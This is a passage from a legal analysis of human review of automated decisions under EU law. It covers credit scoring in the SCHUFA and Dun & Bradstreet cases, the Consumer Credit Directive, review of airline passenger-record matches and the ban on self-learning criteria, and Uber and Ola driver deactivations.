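Under the court's approach, what the bank's employees do matters only under the third condition, not the second, because a bank whose staff really weigh other evidence does not draw strongly on the score. After *OQ*, rubber-stamping at the bank can also turn the agency's score into a decision. The same score may therefore be a prohibited decision when it goes to one bank but only information when it goes to another, and the agency can't easily tell which.

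If the score is a decision, SCHUFA may not compute it without an exception. This judgment confirmed the regulators' reading of Article 22(1) as a prohibition, so OQ did not have to object first. The Wiesbaden court could see only one possible exception, section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act, and doubted that it qualified, because it regulates how scores are used, not how they are created. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but pointed out that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if section 31 did not qualify.

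The judgment also closed the gap in paragraph 3, which doesn't mention decisions that a law authorises. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions, including credit scoring, must also give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The phrase "draws strongly" came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU did not define it. The judgment also uses the phrase "determining role", and German-speaking courts use *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisive". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), published a week after the judgment, noted that a score is less clearly a decision than a refusal of credit is, and that the CJEU had relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do. The vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, later objected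 that decisive influence still had no general definition.

The judgment's only clear standard is "almost all cases". If a bank refuses 97 out of 100 applicants with low scores, it probably draws strongly on the scores, but the judgment gives little guidance if the bank refuses only 60. The refusal rate can also mislead. People with low scores often have low incomes or heavy debts, and the bank might have refused many of the 97 even without a score. Better evidence would be how the bank treats applicants with a good income and a low score, or whether its software lets an employee approve them at all. Outsiders can check neither, so the later cases have largely been about who must prove what.

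LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, offers one solution in its judgment *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). If a company pays for an agency's services, the court presumes that the score decisively influenced the company's decision, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Companies don't usually pay for information they intend to ignore, but a bank may buy a score and give it modest weight, so payment alone is weak evidence of decisive influence.

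In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set a stricter requirement: somebody has to establish a concrete decision, the score's influence on it and its effect on the person. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. The lower court found that companies treated such scores as a decisive factor and that a refusal to let customers pay by invoice or instalments could follow automatically. It did not find out whether the mail-order company had refused this man anything. The agency complained that it would have to give an explanation because it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime", and the judges agreed that this possibility was not enough.

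Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and the higher regional court in Dresden ordered it to disclose, among other things, the weights of the most important criteria. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set those rulings aside because the Dresden court had not checked whether a company had turned any of the four down because of a score. But Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the federal court also made this link between score and refusal easier to prove. If a person shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards, the court presumes that the score was decisive. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) adds that several higher regional courts had asked for more than the federal court did, but that SCHUFA's replies from 2023, tables of scores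 and ratings with a reference to its website, would not have been an adequate explanation.

Timing is weak evidence by itself. A bank normally looks up the score shortly before it decides, so the presumption will apply to most refusals, including those that had more to do with the applicant's income. The presumption is still sensible, because the bank's records show why it refused and the applicant can't see them. SCHUFA may have to ask banks for those records to rebut the presumption, which gives it a reason to find out how they use its scores.

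Beata Hubrig, a Berlin lawyer, welcomes the presumption but objects to its condition. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), she writes that people may see how the algorithm works only once they have lost the loan or the flat. Martin Baumann of noyb, a privacy organisation, told the Berliner Morgenpost (*Schufa*) that the condition gradually weakens the right of access. The objection is strong for explanations, since someone who plans to buy a house would like to understand a bad score before a bank sees it. It matters less for human intervention, which people seek after a refusal anyway, when they have a decision to point to and the presumption helps them.

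Germany has changed its rule on scoring. A bill to add section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act reached parliament in May 2024 but failed. The governing coalition then put the section into the consumer credit bill. According to inSüdthüringen's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*, from 20 November 2026 agencies must disclose on request all scores from the past twelve months, the data they used and the criteria with the greatest influence. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, supported the aim but thought the February draft did not provide legal certainty, and it opposed the draft's complete ban on address data.

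Sources disagree on whether people must still show a refusal first. According to Reuters, the new law doesn't make the explanation depend on negative consequences. Hubrig expects the old threshold to return, because the new section stays close to the GDPR. The vzbv reads *OQ* as letting a member state regulate credit scoring only where the score has a decisive influence. This gives Hubrig some support, because a court that agreed would have to read the threshold back into the German rule.

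### A reviewer at the bank or at the agency

Suppose that an applicant like OQ asks for a human review. Either company could provide the reviewer.

The bank's employee may have the authority to grant the loan, but an internal rule against lending below a certain score removes that authority, whatever her job title. She can ask for payslips and listen to the applicant. Under the old system, though, SCHUFA kept the score's calculation secret, so she could only follow the score or disregard it, without being able to judge whether it was right or find out which entries had lowered it.

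An employee of the agency, by contrast, has full authority over the score but does not grant loans. He has access to the model and the file, so he can discover that a debt belongs to a namesake, delete it and run the model again. The bank may still refuse the applicant, or may have closed the application long ago. The employee also lacks much of the relevant data. SCHUFA says that companies also look at other factors, such as the applicant's available income, and the bank holds that information.

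The applicant's own account is particularly hard for the agency to use. Suppose she missed payments because she was in hospital for three months and has since paid everything back. The bank's employee can decide that this is unlikely to happen again and lend her the money. The agency's employee could believe her and still not know what to do with the score, which describes how people with such records usually behave. If he raised it from 80 to 90% out of sympathy, it would no longer be the model's estimate, and other companies would rely on a figure he had more or less made up. He might withhold the score or attach a note, but a bank whose software reads only the number would not see the note.

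*OQ* nevertheless suggests that the agency should provide the review. Article 22(3) gives people a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", and when the score is the decision, the controller is the company that computed it. The bank may also be responsible for a decision of its own, a possibility the CJEU mentioned but did not pursue. A good review would probably need an employee from each company. The agency's employee could check and correct the entries, rerun the model and report which facts mattered most. The bank's employee could then use this report, the payslips and the applicant's account to decide on the loan. The judgment doesn't require the two companies to organise this.

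The bank could also avoid the problem by having an employee make a real decision on every application, so that the bank no longer draws strongly on the score. At ten minutes for each of SCHUFA's 340,000 daily enquiries, this would take almost 57,000 hours a day, or about 7,000 full-time employees. SCHUFA had around 10,000 business customers when tagesschau reported on the judgment in 2023, so the average would be less than one employee per company. Ten minutes of an employee's time is a small cost for a car loan, but it might use up much of the profit on a phone contract.

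### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In the other leading case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency argued that this was a trade secret, but lost in court in 2019. CK had learned only that the method gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received also showed a very good credit standing, although the operator had rejected her for a bad one.

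CK tried to have the 2019 ruling enforced, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert listed the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency was also to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

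The CJEU set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). People have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the controller from explaining it. The expert's formula alone would not have met this standard, because most people could not follow it. The agency also had to explain the difference between the good score it had shown CK and the bad one the operator apparently relied on.

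The CJEU held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would endanger a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that a member state may not fix the result in advance.

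The explanation is meant to let the person use the rights in Article 22(3). CK needs to know enough to say "that isn't my address" or "I closed that account years ago". The counterfactual explanation that the court suggested could also help her see what to contest, for example if she learns that five more years at the same address would have got her the contract.

A reviewer needs more than that because he has to find mistakes that CK has not noticed. The expert's list is much better for this than the court's concise explanation. With the formula and the value for each factor, he could recalculate the score, see the effect of every entry, and notice if somebody aged 29 received far fewer points than somebody aged 30. The reasons for not simply giving CK a formula don't apply to an employee with training and suitable software. The judgment leaves the agency free to give its own reviewer everything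 on the list but doesn't require it to, because the case was about what CK could demand.

The mobile operator's reviewer gains even less. The right of access belongs to CK, so the operator learns only what she passes on or what its contract with the agency provides. If the agency claims a trade secret, the complete information goes to an authority or a judge. A judge in Vienna could therefore know much more about the score than the reviewer who reconsiders the refusal.

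CK's experience also shows that a clear explanation can describe the wrong calculation. A reviewer who read only the information sent to CK would have seen an excellent credit standing and no reason for the refusal. Before considering any explanation, a reviewer should check that it describes the score the other company actually received.

### Twelve criteria and 999 points

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026 (company results for April, reported in BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, 2026). It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria. In an interview with Leitz for *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score*, the consumer lawyer Julia Gerhards says that the old system used more than 250 features. Hesse (2026) puts the figure at around 100 in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. The two may be counting different things, because the old system consisted of a basic score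 and six industry-specific scores.

Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, and anyone can add them up. The maximum values published in mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* total 999.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Condition for the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | None |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | No enquiries |
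| Enquiries outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years or more |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | No loan or a short one |
| Mortgage | 55 | Has one |
| Identity check | 38 | Completed |
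| Most recent credit line | 36 | None, or at least two years old |
| Status of instalment loans | 19 | Repaid as agreed |

SCHUFA calls a score of 776 points or more excellent, 709 to 775 good, 642 to 708 acceptable, and anything lower "sufficient". About 62% of people have an excellent score. About 8% have an open payment default and get no score.

This is much closer to the benefits calculation in the previous section than to the bank's 400 variables. Suppose a woman's file contains four enquiries from phone companies and online shops that were really about a namesake. They earn her no points for that criterion, which leaves her with 641. Without them she gets the full 99 points and has 740, which takes her from "sufficient" to "good". The points are simply added, so a reviewer can work this out on paper without considering whether the enquiries interacted with her address or her credit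 card. At the two minutes per entry assumed for the invented bank, he could check the whole file in 24 minutes, whereas 250 features would take more than eight hours.

He can also see which factors raise the score. A tenant who has just moved, has no credit card and recently opened a first bank account could lose up to 299 points without missing a payment. That would leave 700, two classes below "excellent". A bank employee who sees that the missing points come from a recent move and a short history can ask the applicant about them, which would have been hard with the old percentage. She can then decide that they do not matter for somebody with a secure job.

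However, the sum shows only that SCHUFA followed its own table, not that 20 years at one address deserve 94 points or that a mortgage deserves 55. The vzbv (2026) evaluated complaints to consumer advice centres from March to May 2026 and found people whose scores had fallen, sometimes sharply, when the system changed, although they had done nothing differently. SCHUFA's two systems had scored the same person differently, and a payslip couldn't show which score was right.

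Outsiders also struggle to examine the data behind the models. In July 2026, as Hubrig recounts, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records, which it used to train models and calculate historical scores. SCHUFA had not mentioned the archive to people who asked for their data. It said it needed the records to develop its methods scientifically, and announced in October that it would disclose them on request.

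The other entries need checking too. Gerhards told Leitz that the free online account makes it easier to find the mistakes that repeatedly turn up in SCHUFA's data, but that checking the data should not be the consumer's job. A person knows when she last moved, but is less likely to know how many companies asked about her in the past year or which of those enquiries SCHUFA counts.

The new score can help a reviewer only if the company used it. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched, including only eight of the 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisory authority and get its approval before switching. The old basic score is to disappear by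 the end of 2028, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BGH erleichtert Einklagen von Informationen bei Schufa* (2026). Until then, an applicant can add up the twelve numbers that make up the new score, but the bank may be using a different one.

Some companies also receive more than the twelve criteria. SCHUFA advertises that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time. In September 2026, NDR and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that other models existed alongside it, including a separate score for mortgages, as Hesse reports. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) notes that companies can obtain additional credit data on request and that SCHUFA rejects the accusation of secrecy. There may be good reasons for a separate mortgage score, since a 30-year loan carries different risks from a small retail purchase. But a reviewer of a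 refused mortgage would have to recheck that score, which the public table does not explain. If a bank feeds the 999-point score into its own model, the table explains only one of the inputs.

### A right to a review by the lender

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, makes the bank responsible for human review. Under Article 18, if a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request human intervention. This entitles the consumer to receive a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, to express a point of view, and to have both the assessment and the loan decision reviewed. A lender that rejects an application after an automated assessment must tell the consumer about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

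The directive applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, which today covers almost any loan for which the bank obtains a SCHUFA score. The applicant therefore still gets a review when an employee's real part in the decision takes it outside Article 22. She does not have to prove that the bank drew strongly on the score.

The right has formally applied since 20 November 2026. Member states had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026) and apply them a year later. Consumers can generally rely on a directive against a private bank only through national law, so the right is delayed wherever a country is late. In April 2026, five months after the adoption deadline, Germany was still debating its bill, which also contained the coalition's new scoring rule.

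The directive assigns the review to the reviewer who has authority over the loan. Lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and verify it, if necessary with independent documents. They may not use sensitive data, such as health records, or information from social networks. The reviewer can therefore make a fresh decision from payslips and bank statements, but the lender may grant the loan only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay it.

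The reviewer still doesn't fully understand the score, but the bank now has to deal with that, because it must explain the logic of its assessment and can hardly answer that only SCHUFA knows it. It will have to get the information from SCHUFA, buy a score that it can explain, or rely less on scores. This gives banks a reason to move to the twelve criteria sooner. The directive doesn't specify how much time the reviewer should spend or how well she should understand the model, so a bank could still formally comply by having an employee read out the main factors and confirm the refusal.

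The directive also leaves out many people with bad scores. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages, which have their own directive, or tenancies. An ordinary phone contract is outside it too, because paying monthly for a continuing service is not a credit agreement. CK would therefore still have to rely on Article 22.

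## Airline passenger records: human checks on automated matches

When the authorities screen air passengers, a person has to check every automated match before anyone acts on it. This rule comes from the Passenger Name Record Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2016/681* of the European Parliament and of the Council (2016). The reviewers reject most of the matches, whereas a bank employee who checks a credit score may have little power or reason to depart from it. When the CJEU interpreted the directive, it explained in some detail what a reviewer has to do and what kind of software would make the review pointless.

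### From the booking to the match

A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file an airline creates when someone books a flight. The EU's PNR Directive lists 19 types of data, including the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, means of payment, baggage and companions on the same booking. Airlines only have to send the data they already collect for their own business. They send it to a passenger information unit, which is part of a country's police or another crime-fighting authority. The first transfer is 24 to 48 hours before departure, and the second is once everyone has boarded. The directive covers flights between the EU and other countries, and member states may extend it to flights within the EU.

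Most passenger name record (PNR) data are unverified. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) distinguishes them from the data in the machine-readable part of a passport, because PNR data are what passengers tell the airline. A misspelt name can therefore enter a police search uncorrected.

The unit's software can compare the records with databases, such as lists of wanted people, or with pre-determined criteria, which are patterns that investigators associate with a particular crime. A hypothetical criterion for drug couriers is a return ticket on a certain route, bought in cash the day before departure, for a stay of less than two days. Database searches look for people the authorities already know about, whereas the criteria are meant to find people nobody suspected before. A match against the criteria therefore has more in common with a credit score than a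 database match does.

When the software finds a match, a person at the unit must review it individually "by non-automated means" before passing it on. The police or customs officers who receive it then decide what to do, but Article 7(6) prohibits them from taking a decision that significantly affects someone only because of the automated processing. Both steps are human involvement in the sense used here, since they come before the decision and the passenger doesn't have to ask for them.

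Article 7(6) of the PNR Directive is much like Article 22(1) GDPR, but the two laws cover different activities. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), dated 21 June, explains the boundary. The GDPR applies when an airline collects the data and sends them to the unit. The unit's use of the data to fight terrorism and serious crime falls under the PNR Directive and the separate data protection directive for law enforcement. The judgment therefore doesn't set rules for how a bank reviews a loan, but it is still relevant to Article 22 because both laws rely on a person to catch automated errors and Article 22 barely describes how. For much the same reason, Biltgen (2024), one of the judges who decided the case, discusses it alongside the SCHUFA judgment in the speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*.

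### Why most matches are false

According to the Commission figures that the CJEU relied on, human review found that at least five out of six people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. This does not necessarily mean the software is inaccurate, because even a very accurate search produces mostly false matches if the people it looks for are rare.

Suppose 100 out of a million passengers are people the police have good reason to look for. The software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A reviewer then confirms 90% of the correct matches and mistakenly confirms 1% of the false ones.

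| Stage | People the police seek | Other passengers |
|---|---|---|
| On the flights | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | about 1,000 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 81 | about 10 |

The software correctly clears 99.9% of innocent passengers, but 11 out of 12 matches are false because there are so many innocent passengers. If it flagged 450 innocent passengers instead of 1,000, five out of six matches would be false, as in the Commission's figures. If it flagged 1,000 but the police sought only ten of the million passengers, fewer than 1% of the matches would be correct.

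After the review, 81 of 91 matches are correct, or about 89%. The reviewer can achieve this because she has evidence the software didn't use. If a passenger shares a name with a wanted man, she can compare passport numbers and photographs, or call the authority that issued the warrant. Rereading the booking alone wouldn't tell her whether the passenger is the wanted man.

Checking the matches by hand is also manageable. At 15 minutes each, the 1,090 matches would take about 270 hours to check, whereas checking every passenger would take 250,000 hours. As with the popular employer's applications, there are many files, but each is fairly short.

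Matches against criteria are harder to check because no document states whether somebody is a drug courier. The reviewer may find outside evidence, for example that the buyer paid with a stolen card. But the reviewer may not learn of an innocent explanation, such as a funeral that required a sudden two-day trip, because nobody asks the passenger at this stage. The figure of five out of six covers both kinds of match, so it doesn't show how well reviewers deal with the harder ones.

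The override rate was at least 83%, which suggests that these reviewers were not rubber-stamping the matches. It doesn't show whether they were right, because a match counts as false when a reviewer rejects it. A reviewer who rejects matches all day might reject a correct one out of habit. The review also can't catch the ten people in the example whom the software missed, because it starts with a match.

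Several commentators think the CJEU gave the statistics too little weight. A Verfassungsblog (2023) post points out that the court never said how many false matches would make the system disproportionate, and that it did not address the base-rate problem, although this had come up at the hearing. *Did the PNR judgment address the core issues raised by mass surveillance?* (Korff, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the court and its Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide. The court had reasoned that false matches limited the system's suitability but did not remove it, because the searches had already found dangerous passengers.

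That is a reasonable answer if a false match does the passenger little harm. The court noted that every match leads to a careful analysis of somebody's data, and that PNR data as a whole can reveal relationships, finances, eating habits and health. A thousand such analyses to find 90 people may be acceptable for terrorism. The case is much weaker if they find only nine, or if the crime is less serious, and the court gave national authorities no number to work with.

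### What the reviewers have to do

The case began when the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The CJEU kept the directive in force by reading it so narrowly that one commentary was titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, though its author objected that an instrument of indiscriminate surveillance had survived.

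Human review was central to the court's decision to uphold the system. The court held that, because there are so many false matches, the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the check that follows. The unit may pass a match on only if the review finds something that can support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and it must hold the match back if it has reason to believe the result is discriminatory. Reviewers therefore start from the assumption that a match alone proves nothing. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

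Member states must lay down clear and precise rules for the reviewers, and each unit must set objective review criteria so that its staff treat similar cases alike. Without common criteria, one reviewer might clear every passenger who has a plausible reason for travelling while another passes them all on. The EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) similarly states that a police officer's "purely subjective expectation" is not enough to establish the required link between a crime and air travel.

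The units must also document the whole process, including the human review, so that they and others can check whether it was lawful. This requirement goes further than the guidelines on Article 22. An auditor could use the records to find out, for example, whether reviewers confirm more matches late on Friday afternoons.

Finally, the authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, give it preference over the machine's. If a reviewer clears a passenger completely, the police should never hear of the match, so this rule probably matters most when she confirms only part of the match. She may find, for instance, that the passenger is the person in the database but that the entry concerns a minor offence. The police then can't use the original match to treat him as a serious criminal.

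These requirements correspond fairly well to authority, capability and thorough assessment. The reviewer has the authority to stop a match and criteria for assessing it, and others can use the records to check whether she applied them. The court added that the units must have enough staff and equipment, which the guidelines on Article 22 don't specify.

Objective criteria can also be too rigid. If a unit writes them as a checklist that turns every case into a yes or no, the reviewer carries out a second algorithm by hand and cannot consider facts missing from the list, such as a passenger's trip to a funeral. The court wanted an individual review, so the criteria should presumably structure the reviewer's judgement and leave room for facts nobody anticipated.

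The reviewer is supposed to verify that the automated processing doesn't discriminate, but this is probably too much for one person. The Court of Justice held that the ban on discrimination also covers neutrally worded criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A reviewer can see at once if a criterion mentions religion, but no single file will show that a criterion about routes and travel dates mostly flags pilgrims. The passenger information unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority, who both have to monitor the processing for discrimination, can use the unit's records to compare hundreds of matches.

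A correct match can also be a poor basis for a decision. Biltgen recalls a 2006 judgment about two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens. Spain refused them visas or entry solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, a shared European police and border database. The alerts identified the right men but gave no reasons. The CJEU held that Spain should have checked whether the men posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, and that Germany should have supplied the information Spain needed for that check. A Spanish official who only confirmed the men's identity would not have reviewed the decision, just as a bank employee doesn't review a credit score by confirming that it belongs to the applicant.

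### Software that changes its own criteria

The CJEU held that a unit comparing passenger data with criteria may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

The court's first argument was that the directive uses the term "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria that the software changes during use are not determined in advance.

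The court's second argument was that the opacity of artificial intelligence might make it impossible to understand why a program arrived at a match. A reviewer who doesn't know why the software flagged a passenger can't judge whether the reason was good, so the review required by the directive might become redundant. The passenger would have the same difficulty in court, especially in trying to show that the result was discriminatory, and might lose the effective remedy that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

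The two arguments don't cover the same systems. Suppose a program has a single criterion, the number of days between booking and departure, and adjusts that number every month based on earlier matches. The first argument excludes this program because nobody has approved the new number, even though a reviewer can read the number and understand the match. The bank's 400-variable model, by contrast, could run unchanged for ten years and still be just as hard to understand.

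The court didn't say that the judgment also excludes complex models that stay fixed. A Verfassungsblog post on machine learning describes the passage as ambiguous, and interprets it as implying that units may use such algorithms to set the criteria only under very strict conditions. The directive offers some support for allowing this, because it lets units analyse PNR data to create or update criteria. For example, software might discover that couriers on one route tend to book through the same two travel agencies. An official could examine the finding, discard one of the agencies because it mainly serves a local immigrant community, and write the rest down as a rule. The reviewer would then have a written rule to check, even though the idea came from software.

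It would be different if the unit used the trained model itself as the criterion. Freezing the model lets the unit reproduce a match months later, test the model on different groups of passengers, and show a judge the version that was in use. If the model changes every night, the unit can't do this unless it stores each version. But if a frozen model outputs only a risk of 87%, the reviewer still has no reason for the match.

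The court's other requirements would also be difficult to meet. The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected, and must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, though the authorities may at first withhold the criteria from him. If he goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including how the programs work, and he must be able to do the same unless state security is at risk. A unit could perhaps meet these requirements with a fixed model of moderate size and good explanation software. The second argument applies in full to a large, opaque model, even if nobody has changed it.

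However, a reviewer doesn't always need to know why the software produced a match. She can clear a wanted man's namesake by looking at his passport. With good outside evidence, she can also decide for herself whether a passenger is suspicious, much as the bank clerk could decide afresh from payslips. But if she doesn't know why the software picked out a passenger, she can't tell whether it was because of something he did or because of a proxy for his ethnic origin. Opacity does most harm where there is little outside evidence and discrimination is a serious possibility, as is generally the case with matches against criteria.

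The exclusion does not directly apply to Article 22, which doesn't mention pre-determined criteria, and in the Dun & Bradstreet case the CJEU required an explanation of complicated scoring but did not prohibit it. The argument about opacity applies more broadly, though. If Article 22(3) entitles a rejected applicant to a real review, and the reviewer has no independent evidence, then someone must be able to tell the reviewer why the model rejected the applicant. A controller that can't provide this explanation will find it hard to argue that its review is more than a formality.

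### The French ruling of 2018

France's constitutional council, the Conseil constitutionnel, had considered self-changing algorithms four years earlier, in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* of 12 June 2018. A group of senators had challenged a law that adapted French data protection rules to the GDPR. The law also allowed public authorities to take more individual decisions by algorithm alone.

The council accepted the law with conditions. An authority must have enough control over its algorithm, and any changes to it, to explain to a person clearly and in detail how the algorithm handled their case. The council concluded that an authority may not base an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

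This is close to the CJEU's position, and neither ruling rules out a system whose changes a human approves. But the French ruling concerns only decisions made without any human involvement, so an authority could avoid it by having an official make the decision. The CJEU excluded self-learning systems even though a person reviews every match. Its ruling therefore weighs more heavily against the idea that a human check can make up for an opaque system.

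The French council was stricter about secrecy. If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without harming a protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. The council also noted that an authority deciding an administrative appeal may not rely exclusively on the algorithm again, so simply rerunning it is not enough. This requirement comes closer to the human intervention in Article 22(3) than anything in the PNR judgment.

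Neither ruling explains what human approval of a change has to involve. An engineer who clicks "accept" on 400 new weights every month has validated them in some sense, but approval is meaningful only if the engineer understands what the change does. Reviewers who later check the system's matches face the same problem of understanding.

### Practice since the judgment

In March 2025, almost three years after the CJEU's 2022 judgment, the EDPB reported that some member states had begun to adapt but that there was still a "substantial lack of implementation efforts". It called on them to change both their practice and their laws. Kuskonmaz (2026) treats the judgment as only the first of the legal challenges reshaping the directive.

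The EDPB also wants the reasonable suspicion standard to apply before the software runs, to the facts and evidence a unit uses to target travellers. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with the directive's aim of finding people nobody suspected. It makes more sense as a demand for narrower criteria, which would reduce false matches. If the unit in the example searched only 10,000 passengers on a few routes and 50 of them were people the police sought, the same software would produce 45 correct matches and about 10 false ones.

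Two EU regulations from 2025 govern the collection and transfer of passport data, known as advance passenger information. One of them serves law enforcement and prevails over the PNR Directive where the two overlap. According to the directive's preamble, such data should help verify identities and so reduce checks on innocent people. This should spare some people who share a name with a suspect, but it doesn't help to assess travellers flagged for how they booked, such as buying a ticket the day before a flight.

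Limiting how long passenger data is kept protects privacy but may also create extra work for reviewers. The directive allows a unit to keep the record of a cleared match for as long as it holds the underlying booking data, originally five years, so that the software doesn't flag the same person again. The CJEU held that units may keep data for more than six months only for passengers with an objective link to terrorism or serious crime. A man who shares a name with a fugitive and flies to see his family once a year has no such link. The unit may therefore have to delete the record of his cleared match, and a reviewer will then have to clear him again before his next flight.

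## Uber and Ola: drivers blocked after fraud and rating checks

Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber found out they had been blocked when they could no longer log in to work. Uber's software blocked some of them without any human check. Others lost their accounts after two employees had looked at the case, and two Dutch courts disagreed about whether those employees had made any real difference. Ola, a competitor whose software deducted money from drivers' pay, was in court at the same time.

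### From a flagged trip to a closed account

Uber's systems looked for drivers who took detours to inflate the fare, or who accepted trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. To find such a detour, a program has to compare the car's locations with a more direct route and check what the passenger paid. Uber's fraud program, ERAF, applied dozens of rules of this sort, as the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains. Uber handled customer ratings in a separate process.

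*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes Ola's systems for detecting irregularities, profiling drivers' earnings and assigning trips, as well as the penalties for rides that Ola considered invalid. The consequences for drivers differed between these processes.

| Trigger | Consequence | Human role beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Uber suspects fraud | Temporary block | None, according to the Dutch data protection authority |
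| Uber's risk team confirms the suspicion | Permanent deactivation | Two employees must agree |
| Low customer ratings at Uber | Temporary block | None, according to the authority |
| Persistently low ratings at Uber | Permanent deactivation | None, according to the authority; Uber disputes this |
| Ola considers a ride invalid | Deduction from the driver's pay | None |

Uber told the drivers in the main court case that their deactivation was final. BDK Advokati reports that three of the four deactivation messages did not say what the driver had done. To defend himself, a driver who received one of these would first have had to guess which of perhaps thousands of trips had led to the deactivation.

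### Two untested stories in early 2021

In the first case to reach judgment, the British App Drivers & Couriers Union sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of six dismissed drivers. Uber did not appear, so the district court issued a default judgment on 24 February 2021. The court stated that the dismissals had rested solely on automated processing, and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers and pay 150,000 euros in fines and compensation, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). Uber said it had heard of the case only in April because the union's lawyers had not followed the proper procedure.

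On 11 March the same court decided a separate case about four other drivers. Three were from Britain and one was from Lisbon, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This time Uber appeared and described its procedure. Its software sent a fraud signal to a specialised team, whose members investigated the facts using internal protocols and their own experience. Uber closed an account only if two of them agreed. The court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" (De Clercq, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*) and so found no breach of Article 22.

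The two seemingly contradictory results have the same weakness, because each relied on statements that nobody contested, from the drivers in February and from Uber about its team in March. Gellert and colleagues explain that Dutch civil procedure treats such statements as proven. They considered the March case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. That was reasonable on the facts before the court, but nobody had tested how the team worked.

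The court ordered Uber to show two of the four drivers the personal data behind the decision, because the company had not told them which behaviour it considered fraudulent (WageIndicator's *March 2021*). Those drivers could then check the data, even though the court had accepted the human review.

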